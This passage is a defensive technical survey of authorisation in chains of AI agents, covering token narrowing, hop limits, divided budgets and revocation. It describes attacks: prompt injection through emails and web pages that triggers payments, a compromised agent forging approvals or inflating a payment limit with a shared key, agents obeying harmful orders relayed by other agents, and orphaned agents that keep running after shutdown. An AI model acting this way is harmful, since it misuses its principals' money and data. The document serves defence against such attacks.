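| Broker | Spend $600, read product plans, read sales figures | Spend $800, read product plans | Spend $600, read product plans |
| Analyst | Spend $300, read product plans, read sales figures | Spend $500, read product plans, read sales figures | Spend $300, read product plans |

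The broker tries to hand on the sales figures, but it doesn't hold them, so the analyst can't get them from it. The seller receives a payment and no permissions. (The rule caps each agent separately, so three analysts with 300 dollars each could still overspend together unless something keeps a running total.)

The proof doesn't show that the sets are sensible. If the firm gives its purchasing agent every file it owns, a later agent may end up with every file too. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request such as "summarize and send the report" expresses a goal, and that a program can't check an action against a goal. Somebody has to turn the request into a list of permitted files, recipients and times. The analyst's owner could make the list of what the analyst needs as broad as they like, so the firm should write it or at least approve it.

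An agent may also receive permissions by two routes, say from two brokers. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) defines the limit separately for each route. Each request must rely on one particular route, so the agent can't combine permissions from both.

### Tokens that can only shrink

In practice, services enforce a rule like this rather than trusting agents to follow it. An agent presents a token, a piece of data that states its permissions, and the service checks the token before doing anything.

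The most familiar system is OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let one app use another. Under its token exchange procedure, the purchasing agent sends its token to an authorisation server and asks for a narrower one for the broker. The server determines how much narrower the new token is. The new token can name the broker as the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) goes too far in objecting that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. But servers don't have to include the nested record, and services must not base access decisions on the earlier actors.

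Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the holder of a permission narrow it. The issuer uses a secret key to calculate a code for the original permission. To add "at most 300 dollars", the broker puts that code and the new restriction through a one-way function and passes on the resulting code in place of the old one. The analyst can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't work backwards to remove one. The data market checks the token by repeating the calculation from the secret key, so anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one.

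Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures. Each handover adds a signed block, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token without being able to forge it. Prakash builds on Biscuit for delegation between agents. In that design, each new block names the two agents and the purpose of the handover, and the token fails if a block would widen any permission. A block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five handovers takes less than a millisecond.

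Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use a chain of signed grants. When one agent delegates to another:

- the action and the resource stay the same
- the number of permitted calls can't rise
- the expiry time can't move later
- the number of further handovers allowed must fall by at least one.

A gateway in front of the tools checks the chain from the last agent back to the original grant. At each hop it verifies the signature, compares the grant with the one above it, and checks that nobody has withdrawn it. Checking a three-level chain takes about 0.15 milliseconds. In controlled tests, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session. But AgentCap's budget counts calls, not dollars, so the analyst's 300-dollar limit would need a separate rule.

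The designs differ mainly in who has to be available, and whom the checker has to trust, when an agent uses a token:

| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit and similar signed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow a token | The authorisation server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Who can check it | The server, or services that accept its tokens | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the public key |
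| Delay | A request to the server at each handover | Local calculation | Local calculation |
| Early withdrawal | Immediate if services ask the server at each use | Needs a separate list of withdrawn tokens | Needs a separate list of withdrawn tokens |
| Use between organisations | Their servers need a prior arrangement | They must share a secret | They must agree whose public key to accept |

The delay row matters least. In Prakash's test with a real language model, the whole scheme added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086 per cent of the total time of about 2.7 seconds. A 50-millisecond trip to a central server would have added less than 2 per cent.

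Central checking works better for withdrawing permissions, but offline checking works better for trust between organisations. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) finds that OAuth works well for agents inside one organisation but may fall short when they cross into others. The firm's purchase could involve four companies, so it would probably need signed tokens for the handovers and a central check before any large payment. AgentCap wouldn't yet cover this case, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work.

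### How 120 euros became 9,000

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested how well such protections hold up over several hops. They built a medical reimbursement process on A2A, with invented patient data. A client asks a patient agent for a reimbursement, the patient agent passes the request to a hospital agent, and the hospital agent sends it to an insurance agent, which decides. The researchers added protection in layers:

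| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the ordinary A2A process | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the agent now calling | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorisation, which travels down the chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A new signature by the sender on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

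The researchers then tried 15 attacks, such as impersonating a sender, changing the amount or beneficiary, inserting an extra agent, and sending an old request again. The checks rejected 14. The other attack, tested against the path check alone, added permission to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient agent had given the hospital agent. It succeeded because the path check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order but didn't implement the overlap rule, so it never compared one agent's permissions with the next agent's.

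A separate test assumed that the hospital agent was dishonest and had its normal keys, including a secret key that the participants shared for creating and checking the authorisation evidence. When the agent raised the maximum payment from 120 euros to 9,000, recalculated the evidence with the shared key, and signed a new request with its own key, the request passed every check.

None of the cryptography had failed. The hospital agent's signature correctly showed that it had sent the message and that nobody had altered the message since. The code on the evidence correctly showed that somebody with the shared key had produced it. Neither showed that the amount was the one originally authorised. If the patient agent had signed the 120-euro limit with a key that only it held, the hospital agent couldn't have replaced the limit. With a Biscuit token, the hospital agent could have added a block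 that mentioned 9,000 euros, but the insurer would still have applied the 120-euro limit in the original block.

The program's clean record on the other attacks doesn't show how it would handle one the researchers hadn't thought of. They repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, but the program runs the same fixed checks every time. The participants also knew the path in advance. If a broker picks its analyst on the day, the party in the insurer's position has no expected list of names to check against.

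Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, isolated the same weakness. In their four-agent pipeline, a corrupted reviewing agent forged approvals for forbidden actions on a database of emails. Without protection, every forbidden action went ahead. With signed tokens and a separate check against a written policy, none did, although the reviewer was still corrupted. The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key. Tokens alone now worked no better than no protection, while the policy check alone still stopped everything. (They wrote the policy themselves and tested it on only 60 tasks, so this doesn't show that a policy for a real business would be as complete.)

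For the firm, this means the data market should check a payment against a limit the broker can't rewrite, rather than accept it just because the broker signed the message correctly.

### Harm within the permitted limits

Even if the token's limits are enforced perfectly, the analyst can still spend its 300 dollars on worthless data. An attacker can also influence how it spends the money. For example, if the analyst is allowed to pay data sellers, a web page could contain hidden instructions to pay a particular account, and that payment might satisfy every limit in the token.

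AgentCap addresses part of this by tracking where sensitive details come from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in an untrusted document, the gateway refuses the payment. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, AgentCap as a whole cut the attack success rate from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks used details that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, and others only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which no gateway for tools can prevent. The completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

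Another remedy is to check important actions against the principal's original request. *MasDrift* (2026) tested different arrangements of agents on 600 harmless tasks. Checking each high-impact action this way kept agents within their authority and barely hindered their work, but relying on the delegation chain to preserve the limits was not enough to do so. Each agent would therefore have to pass on the firm's request for a market report, unedited, until it reached the analyst.

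Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. The analyst needs the firm's product plans to write a useful report, and it needs to message sellers to buy data. With both permissions, it can send the plans to a seller. AgentCap lets a policy forbid an agent from holding two such permissions at the same time. That might make the analyst's job impossible, so the firm would do better to give it a summary of the plans without the secret parts.

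The problem is harder when several agents each hold part of a protected record. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split records among agents so that no single message contained a whole one. Another agent then combined the parts and tried to send the record somewhere forbidden. Checking each part separately let 413 of 480 forbidden actions through, while checking all the parts together let none through. The system completed the same 459 of 480 permitted actions with either check.

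Zhang and colleagues built these cases to show the mechanism, so 413 out of 480 doesn't measure how often it happens. When language models wrote the messages themselves, the final agent recovered a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases. The joint check failed to recognise the record in 19 of 168 cases when records were split among as many agents as possible, although every piece was there. It also needs someone who can see all the pieces, and a chain that runs through four companies may have no such person.

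The overlap rule also doesn't apply to the results passed back up the chain, so an analyst that invents its figures has broken no limit. Signatures don't help much here. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a payment that needs approval from two of three signers. An attacker must control two of them to produce a valid approval for a false claim. In the paper's test with Llama 4 Maverick, no false claims got through when too few signers were corrupted, and all of them did when enough were. Requiring more signatures raises the number of parties an attacker must corrupt, provided the signers really are separate, but the firm still has to check the report itself.

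### When one agent borrows another's permissions

The proof of the overlap rule covers only permissions that pass down one chain, but agents usually have others. The broker might hold 600 dollars from the firm, 50,000 dollars of its owner's money, and confidential files from a rival firm that is also a client. If the analyst asks for the rival's sales figures "to complete the report" and the broker agrees, the analyst gets figures it has no right to.

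This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. It occurs when one party uses a permission it has because of a request from another party that lacks it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells Hardy's example, in which a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its debugging output in a file there, which happened to be the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

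Agents are especially prone to this because the request can be an ordinary sentence in something they read. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm who called it but can't detect that the request came from an email.

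In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models available in July 2025 would follow harmful instructions. Seventeen complied when a user gave the instructions directly, 15 when the instructions were hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed them on.

These figures overstate how often models obey, because a model counted as compliant if it gave in even once in up to 18 attempts. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the receiving agent's only job was to follow the other agent's instructions. It may have complied because of that role rather than because it trusted another AI. The role is still realistic, since plenty of agents exist only to do what a coordinating agent tells them.

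A more recent test found much bigger differences between models. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models requested a protected action, such as issuing a payment, when the proof of authorisation was invalid. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, but Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 per cent. The tool checked the proofs and carried out none of the requests. These tasks were milder than those in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, so the low rates may partly reflect the tasks rather than progress. Since brokers may well use whichever model is cheapest, the firm should plan for the higher rates.

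Other recent results suggest that the strongest models still have trouble judging who may give them orders. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks the models could otherwise do, they failed 42.2 per cent when someone other than the user asked for a change, for example by emailing a different password from the one the user had chosen. The stronger models did worse, failing 55 per cent. The senders in the published examples are people, so this is only indirect evidence about requests from agents. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored what other agents had done but responded to apparent authority from above. Each agent in a delegation chain normally takes instructions from the one above it, so a false order that seems to come from that agent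 may be especially persuasive.

Changing which permissions an agent uses protects better than training models to be more suspicious, though that training will also help. When the broker acts on the analyst's request, it should present the token for the firm's job, narrowed to what the analyst may do, instead of its own credential. The service with the rival's files would then refuse the request. Only the broker's owner can set this up, and the files at risk belong to someone else. The firm can't enforce it from outside, but it can ask about it before hiring the broker, and has reason to, because its own product plans will be at the same risk when the broker works for the rival.

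### Taking permissions back

Suppose the firm discovers that an attacker controls the broker. Cancelling the broker's token isn't enough, because the analyst has its own token derived from it. If the data market checks only the analyst's token, the analyst can keep spending. The cancellation has to apply to every later agent too, so AgentCap's gateway checks for withdrawn grants at every hop, not only the last.

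Switching an agent off has the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "orphaned instances" for agents that keep running after the agent supervising them has shut down. If the firm stopped only its purchasing agent, the broker and the analyst might keep working, unaware that it had stopped.

Cutting off everyone below the broker can also go too far. Suppose the purchasing agent has hired two brokers that use the same analyst, and the compromised broker has also hired a translator. *VERA* (2026), a scheme for withdrawing a single link across organisations, compares the agents the principal's authority reaches now with those it would reach without that link. The compromised broker and the translator lose their authority. The analyst stays because the other broker still vouches for it with a separate grant, but it should keep only what that grant allows.

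No method of withdrawing permission works instantly. If tokens last an hour and services check them offline, the analyst could keep working for almost an hour after noon. If services download a list of withdrawn tokens every five minutes, the delay is up to five minutes. In AgentCap's sample policy for a bank, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) limits the "zombie window", in which a cut-off agent can still act, by making an agent's credential work only while the agent above it keeps proving that it is still running. All these methods trade safety against reliability, because the more often tokens need renewing, the more often legitimate work stops when the renewal service fails.

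What an agent can do during the delay depends on the permission. The analyst can spend at most the 300 dollars, whether it has a minute or an hour. But it can copy the product plans in seconds, and withdrawing its permission afterwards doesn't delete the copies. The firm should therefore rely on short-lived permissions for payments and be much more careful about which files it shares.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that cutting off all later agents may not stop a message, reservation or prepared transaction that has already left the chain. If the analyst ordered data at 11:59 and lost permission at 12:00, the seller may still charge for it at 12:05. Someone has to list these pending actions and cancel each one.

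### Restricting a chain when one member goes bad

Withdrawal is a blunt tool when the firm only suspects that something is wrong. Agent-ZTA, Khan and Syed's model, leaves the tokens in place and changes what they allow for the time being. Each time an agent asks to do something, a program outside the language model checks three conditions:

1. The action lies within what the chain originally granted.
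2. The current restrictions on this branch of the work allow it.
3. The policy allows it, given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it.

Because every condition has to hold, a report about one agent can remove permissions from others but never add to the original grant.

Suppose a monitor reports that the broker may be compromised. Under a suitable policy, the analyst could still read the product plans but could no longer spend money, although its own token hasn't changed. If the analyst itself reads a page with hidden instructions, the program can block it from writing or paying and make the purchasing agent, higher up the chain, recheck any action that depends on the analyst's report. An unrelated order for office chairs would continue as normal.

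If a required report is missing or out of date, Agent-ZTA refuses the action. An attacker therefore can't keep its permissions by blocking the monitor's reports, but a broken monitor at the broker's company could also halt the firm's purchase.

AgentCap automates something similar for individual agents. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, which falls by 30 per cent after every refused request or suspicious result. After two such events, the score is 0.39 and the agent can no longer make changes. After three, it is 0.27 and the agent loses all its permissions. This catches an agent that keeps testing the limits, but not one that does all its damage in a single permitted action.

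Khan and Syed present rules and worked examples but no experiment, so nobody yet knows how often Agent-ZTA would stop an attack or interrupt honest work. Agent-ZTA also relies on someone else to detect and report a compromised agent. Inside one company, the security team can do this. In the firm's chain, the broker's owner would have to do it, and the owner loses business by admitting that its agent has been taken over. The firm could make prompt reporting a condition of the contract, backed by a deposit, but the analyst would still keep every permission it was given until a report arrived.

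## Setting a hop limit and a budget

Permission narrowing limits what each agent in a chain may do, but not how many agents the chain can reach. If the broker hires ten analysts and each of them hires ten more, 110 agents could read the firm's product plans, all with valid permission. A hop limit caps how many times permissions can be passed on in succession, but on its own it doesn't limit how many others each agent can hire. A firm usually gets more protection from a budget that agents have to divide.

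### Limiting depth

Internet engineers argued about hop limits in the 1990s while designing SPKI, a system in which a signed certificate gives the holder of an encryption key permission to do something. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999), also called RFC 2693, describes three camps:

- **No control.** Someone who may not delegate can still lend out the key, or run a service that signs requests for other people. A ban would therefore fail, and it might encourage worse security habits.
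- **A yes-or-no control.** Each certificate states whether its holder may pass the permission on. The US Commerce Department, for example, might let manufacturers declare their own encryption software exportable, but want a direct legal agreement with each one. It would then forbid them to delegate further.
- **A number.** Each certificate states how many more levels of delegation it allows, to stop the permission from spreading too far.

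The original design used a number to limit delegation depth, but the group settled on a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission could be delegated. It decided that nobody could predict the right depth, because a user might always need one more level, such as a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also gave only loose control over how far a permission spread, since nothing limited the width of the delegation tree. The group saw the logic of having no control over delegation, but assumed that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. That assumption is less safe for agents, which may hold their credentials as plain text.

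Other standards did adopt numbers, though they count differently. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the internet version of X.509, the standard for the certificates that secure websites use. In this version, an authority's certificate can limit how many further authorities may follow it in a chain. The last certificate doesn't count, so an authority with a limit of 0 can still issue certificates to ordinary websites. *X.509 Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, 2004) applies a similar limit to delegated permissions, but there a limit of 0 means no further delegation. The number K in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a framework for controlling agents' permissions, works the same way, with 0 forbidding onward delegation and 1 allowing a single hop.

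Suppose the firm wants permissions to pass from the purchasing agent to the broker, then to the analyst, and no further. The purchasing agent needs a limit of 1 under the counting rule for X.509 authorities, but 2 under the other two rules. A firm that copies the number from one system to another could therefore allow one hop too many. In both certificate standards, leaving the field out means there is no limit.

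Ibrahim and Li treat K as optional and leave it out of their core model. Their performance tests extended delegation chains by at most two hops, so they don't show how well the framework performs on long chains.

### Working around the limit

*Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) revives the argument for having no control over delegation, this time for AI agents. It argues that hop limits can make a system less secure. Suppose an agent at the limit is allowed to read and update a database, and it wants to run a query with a program it doesn't fully trust. It could safely give the program read-only access, but the limit forbids another hop. The agent may then share its own credential instead, which lets the program change the database in the agent's name, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them made a change.

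An agent can also become an undeclared go-between by passing on another agent's requests as its own. Karp adds that setting a limit requires knowing how other companies work. A limit of three might suit everyone until a supplier adds a security check that needs another handover. He would replace the block with a request, such as "please do not delegate", and have agents record their reasons when they go against it. The logs would then show where the policy needs to change.

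This is a good argument against strict limits on handovers that nobody can see, but it is weaker where a service can observe them. Under the proxy certificate standard, the service receiving a request checks every certificate in the chain and rejects a chain that is too long. Agents can still share a credential secretly, but the agent that lent it remains responsible for what happens under its name. The firm can write that responsibility into the contract and watch for signs of sharing, such as one credential in use from two places at once.

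The X.509 limit ignores certificates that an authority issues to itself, for example when it replaces an old key. A hop limit for agents could likewise ignore handovers between agents with the same owner. In the database case, the agent could then give its half-trusted program a read-only credential without using up a hop, and its owner would answer for both. The firm could keep a strict limit for handovers to a new company, where it may want a direct agreement for the same reason as the Commerce Department.

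### How quickly a chain spreads

SPKI's objection about width matters more for agents than the one about predicting depth. Fan-out is the number of further agents to which one agent delegates. If every agent has a fan-out of b, then a chain with a limit of H hops can reach

b + b² + … + b^H

agents. With three delegates per agent and four hops, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. If each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70 per cent.

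| Fan-out | Hop limit | Agents reached | Chance of at least one bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 11.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 120 | 70.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 110 | 66.9% |

Cutting the hop limit from four to two greatly reduces the number of agents the chain can reach if the fan-out stays at three, but a fan-out of ten cancels nearly all of that reduction. If the firm sets only the hop limit, the other agents decide how many agents the chain reaches.

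The figures also assume that agents go bad independently. If all 120 ran on one model and always failed together, the chance of having a bad agent would be only 1 per cent, but if one was bad, all 120 would be. The expected number of bad agents is 1.2 in both cases.

A fan-out of three is realistic for some current models. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of models on accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started other agents in 89 per cent of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. The averages for other models ranged from 0.2 to 3.2. If every agent delegated to 4.9 others, four hops would reach about 720 agents in total, though the agents in the test didn't necessarily delegate further. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better results, so a cap on fan-out might not make the firm's results much worse.

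### Why trust decay doesn't contain the total

Trust decay looks as though it should solve this problem. Suppose trust halves at every hop, and the firm lets each agent spend 1,000 dollars times its trust. An agent four hops away can then spend only 62.50 dollars. But there are 81 such agents, and together they can spend about 5,060 dollars. Over all four levels, the weights are

3 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.25 + 27 × 0.125 + 81 × 0.0625 = 12.19,

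so the 120 agents can spend about 12,190 dollars between them. Each path looks more cautious the longer it gets, while the total keeps growing.

To see when the total stops growing, let d be the share of trust that survives each hop, and let q = b × d. Each level's total is then q times the total of the level above. Over H levels the sum is

S = q + q² + … + q^H.

Multiplying by q and subtracting gives S − qS = q − q^(H+1), so if q isn't 1,

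S = q × (1 − q^H) ÷ (1 − q).

If q is below 1, q^H shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, and the sum approaches q ÷ (1 − q). If q is 1 or more, every level adds at least as much as the level above it, and the sum grows without limit. With unlimited depth, the total therefore stays finite only if q, the fan-out times the decay factor, is below 1. For the decay factor of 0.8 used earlier, the average fan-out must be below 1.25.

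A finite total can still be large. With a fan-out of three and a decay factor of 0.3, q is 0.9 and the total approaches nine times the original. To keep the total no larger than the original at any depth, q must be at most 0.5, so with three delegates the decay factor can be at most one sixth. Few people would choose a factor that low if they considered only how reliable a single recommendation is.

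EigenTrust avoids this growth because each agent's ratings have to add up to 1. Money can work in the same way.

### Dividing the budget

Say the purchasing agent keeps 400 of its 1,000 dollars and gives the broker 600. The broker keeps 100 and gives one analyst 300 and another 200. Whatever the analysts do, they can't spend more than 500 between them, so the broker's branch can't spend more than 600 and the whole chain can't spend more than 1,000.

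*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves the general version. Its rule is that an agent's own costs plus the budgets it hands out must fit within its own budget. The proof starts with the agents that delegate to nobody, which can spend only what they have. If every agent hired by the broker stays within its budget, the broker's whole branch stays within the broker's budget, and the same step applies at each level up to the top. Total spending therefore stays within the original 1,000 dollars, regardless of the number of hops or the fan-out. If the firm instead gave each of 120 agents its own 1,000-dollar limit, together they could spend 120,000 dollars.

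*Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that the same principle applies to other shared resources, such as computing time and calls to outside services. A hop limit is still useful alongside a divided budget, because intermediaries may take commissions. If each keeps 10 per cent, only 656 of the 1,000 dollars is left after four hops.

The proof is simple, but programs can fail to follow it. *Concordat* (2026), a tool for building agents, subtracts whatever an agent hands on from that agent's own allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand on minus 100 dollars and gain 100 dollars. That version also let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both faults.

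*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses a less obvious problem caused by delays. Suppose the broker gives an analyst 300 dollars, hears nothing for an hour, assumes the analyst has crashed, and takes the money back to hire another. If the first analyst was only slow, its purchase may still go through, and the two analysts then spend 600 dollars from a budget of 300. The paper's rule is that money never becomes available again just because time has passed. The broker has to find out what happened to the first payment, settle it, or write off the 300 dollars. In the firm's chain, the broker could wait to hire a replacement until the data market confirms that it has cancelled the first analyst's permission to pay.

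Such faults are common enough to plan for. The same paper cites an earlier project, Token Budgets, that documented 63 budget overruns in working systems.

### Six ceilings

A budget can cover more than money. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives a chain of agents six ceilings, which can fall but never rise at each handover. A program outside the language models tracks them. Muruaga's proof covers a single chain and leaves open how several delegates should share the ceilings, but the answer follows from what each ceiling limits.

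| Ceiling | What it limits | With several delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Number of further handovers | Copy it to each, and limit fan-out separately |
| Cumulative blast radius | Total harm score of the resources used | Split it |
| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo | Split it |
| Sensitivity class | The most confidential kind of data an agent may handle | Copy it to each |
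| Cross-domain composition | Combinations of actions in different areas | Check all the delegates' actions together |
| Compute cost | Spending on computing | Split it |

If an agent gives each of two delegates its full limit on computing costs, together they can spend twice that limit. But it can pass a rule against handling secret files to ten delegates without weakening the rule. A rule against a combination of actions, such as reading a confidential file and sending it out, needs a record that the delegates share. Otherwise, one delegate could read the file and another could send it out, and neither would have broken the rule alone.

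Blast radius is the hardest of the six to interpret. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems damage to it would affect, how hard that damage is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, and a production database 0.88. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score is no higher than what remains of the agent's ceiling. By default, the ceiling falls to 70 per cent of its previous value at each hop.

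Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach a resource that the agent above it could not reach. The proof combines the overlap rule for permissions with the falling ceilings, and it requires each new agent's recorded consumption to start at that of the agent above it.

The proof doesn't cover how much several delegates can use in total. Suppose the purchasing agent has a ceiling of 1, has used 0.3, and hires three brokers with the remaining 0.7. Each broker has a ceiling of 0.7 and starts with 0.3 already used, which leaves 0.4, enough for one team document. If each broker then keeps its own count, together they can use 1.2, although the purchasing agent had only 0.7 left. With the default factor of 0.7, the total stays bounded at unlimited depth only if each agent hires fewer than about 1.4 delegates on average. The firm should therefore keep one running total for the whole purchase, or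 split what is left among the brokers.

Muruaga tested the design on 99 delegation scenarios with two to eight hops, and all gave the results the rules should produce. This is good evidence that the program implements its rules correctly, but not that the ceilings are sensible.

In a more demanding test, Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call directly into 609 AgentDojo runs, as if the attacker controlled the model. The success rate for data theft fell to zero from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the type of task. The rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for destructive attacks, and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attempts to manipulate things such as calendars and scheduled payments. The protection came mainly from rules against dangerous combinations of actions and from checks against the original task, so these results are little evidence of how well the ceilings work.

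On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the system blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but 60.4 per cent of the attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9 per cent of the thefts succeeded. The protection also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve important actions and by 13.9 points without one.

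### When a hop limit does bound the damage

AgentValve, the payment system that reserves trust capacity along a path, uses a hop limit to bound the damage a malicious buyer can do by paying through honest agents' links and then leaving false negative feedback, which permanently removes those agents' capacity. Its limit on what honest buyers can lose to dishonest sellers depends on the capacity of the links between them, not on the length of the path.

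*AgentValve* proves that if a path can have at most H links, the attacker can remove at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents for every dollar it has paid them. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The attacker needs a link from itself into the honest part of the network. It gets one by paying an honest seller and leaving positive feedback, and the link is only as large as the payment.
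2. At least one link on the attacker's path must be an entry link of this kind. That leaves at most H − 1 links between honest agents.
3. Negative feedback removes capacity from every link on the path, including the entry link. The attacker can therefore use each dollar of entry capacity only once.

(A new buyer can also make a first payment through a trusted seed without having any link, but false feedback on that payment removes at most one dollar for every dollar paid.)

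Suppose H is 4 and the attacker has earned a 10-dollar link by buying from an honest seller. The bound allows it to remove 30 dollars of honest capacity for the 10 it paid, but it can't do quite that well. If it sends a 10-dollar payment to another honest seller, it removes 30 dollars but has now paid honest sellers 20. If it sends the payment to an accomplice, the last link leads out of the honest group, so it removes only 20 dollars for the 10 it paid. A closer calculation in the paper gives a maximum of H − 2 dollars removed per dollar paid to honest sellers when H is at least 3.

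Splitting the payment over many paths doesn't help the attacker, because the parts still add up to the same payment. A hop limit alone doesn't give this protection. An agent in the firm's chain can hire ten others as easily as one, so a chain limited to four hops can still include any number of agents. In AgentValve, the bound is the hop limit times the sum the attacker has paid, which is finite.

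In tests on the network built from Ethereum payments, attacks did less damage than the maximum. On average, five attackers removed 0.5 dollars of honest capacity per dollar with a limit of two links and 3.6 dollars with a limit of eight. With a limit of sixteen, the average fell to about 3.1 dollars, because a longer path is more likely to include a link with little capacity.

A low limit also blocks honest trade. In the same network, 13 of 100 test payments went through when the system allowed a single path of at most two links. With up to four paths of six links, 41 went through. In a simulated market of 8,192 agents that allowed up to eight paths per payment, the success rate was 5 per cent with a limit of four links, 85 per cent with six and 100 per cent with eight. There would be little reason to allow more than eight links in a market of that kind, but no single limit suits every network.

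The bound also has gaps. It counts what the attacker paid, but a refund can return that money without removing the link, so the attack may cost less than the amount counted. The bound covers only permanent damage. A malicious buyer can still tie up capacity by withholding feedback until the deadline passes, then reserve the same capacity again.

### Harms that no budget counts

A divided budget works for money because each dollar can be spent only once, but it doesn't limit the copying of files. An analyst with a 300-dollar limit can copy the firm's product plans without spending any of it, and a thousand agents can each hold a complete copy. If each agent that reads the plans has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the firm can allow at most five readers to keep the chance of a leak below 5 per cent.

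The firm could turn this into a budget by capping the number of readers and letting agents divide the places. It might allow five readers in total, including the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent passes three places to the broker, the broker can use one itself and give two to analysts, which leaves one in reserve. The total can't exceed five, whatever the depth or fan-out. This answers SPKI's objection about width, at least for handovers that the firm's systems can detect, but it can't stop a reader from pasting the plans into a message to someone else.

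A spending limit also leaves out what the firm could lose by acting on a bad report. The firm can limit that loss when it uses the report, for example by changing a tenth of its prices first and watching sales.

Harm to other people is even harder to count. An agent that sends a customer a false accusation has taken one irreversible action, and so has an agent that sends a polite reminder. Muruaga's harm score for sending an outside email is 0.78, whatever the email contains.

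Even a well-designed limit may apply only for a short time. Muruaga's system tracks forbidden combinations of actions only within a session, so an agent can read a confidential file in one session and send it out in the next.
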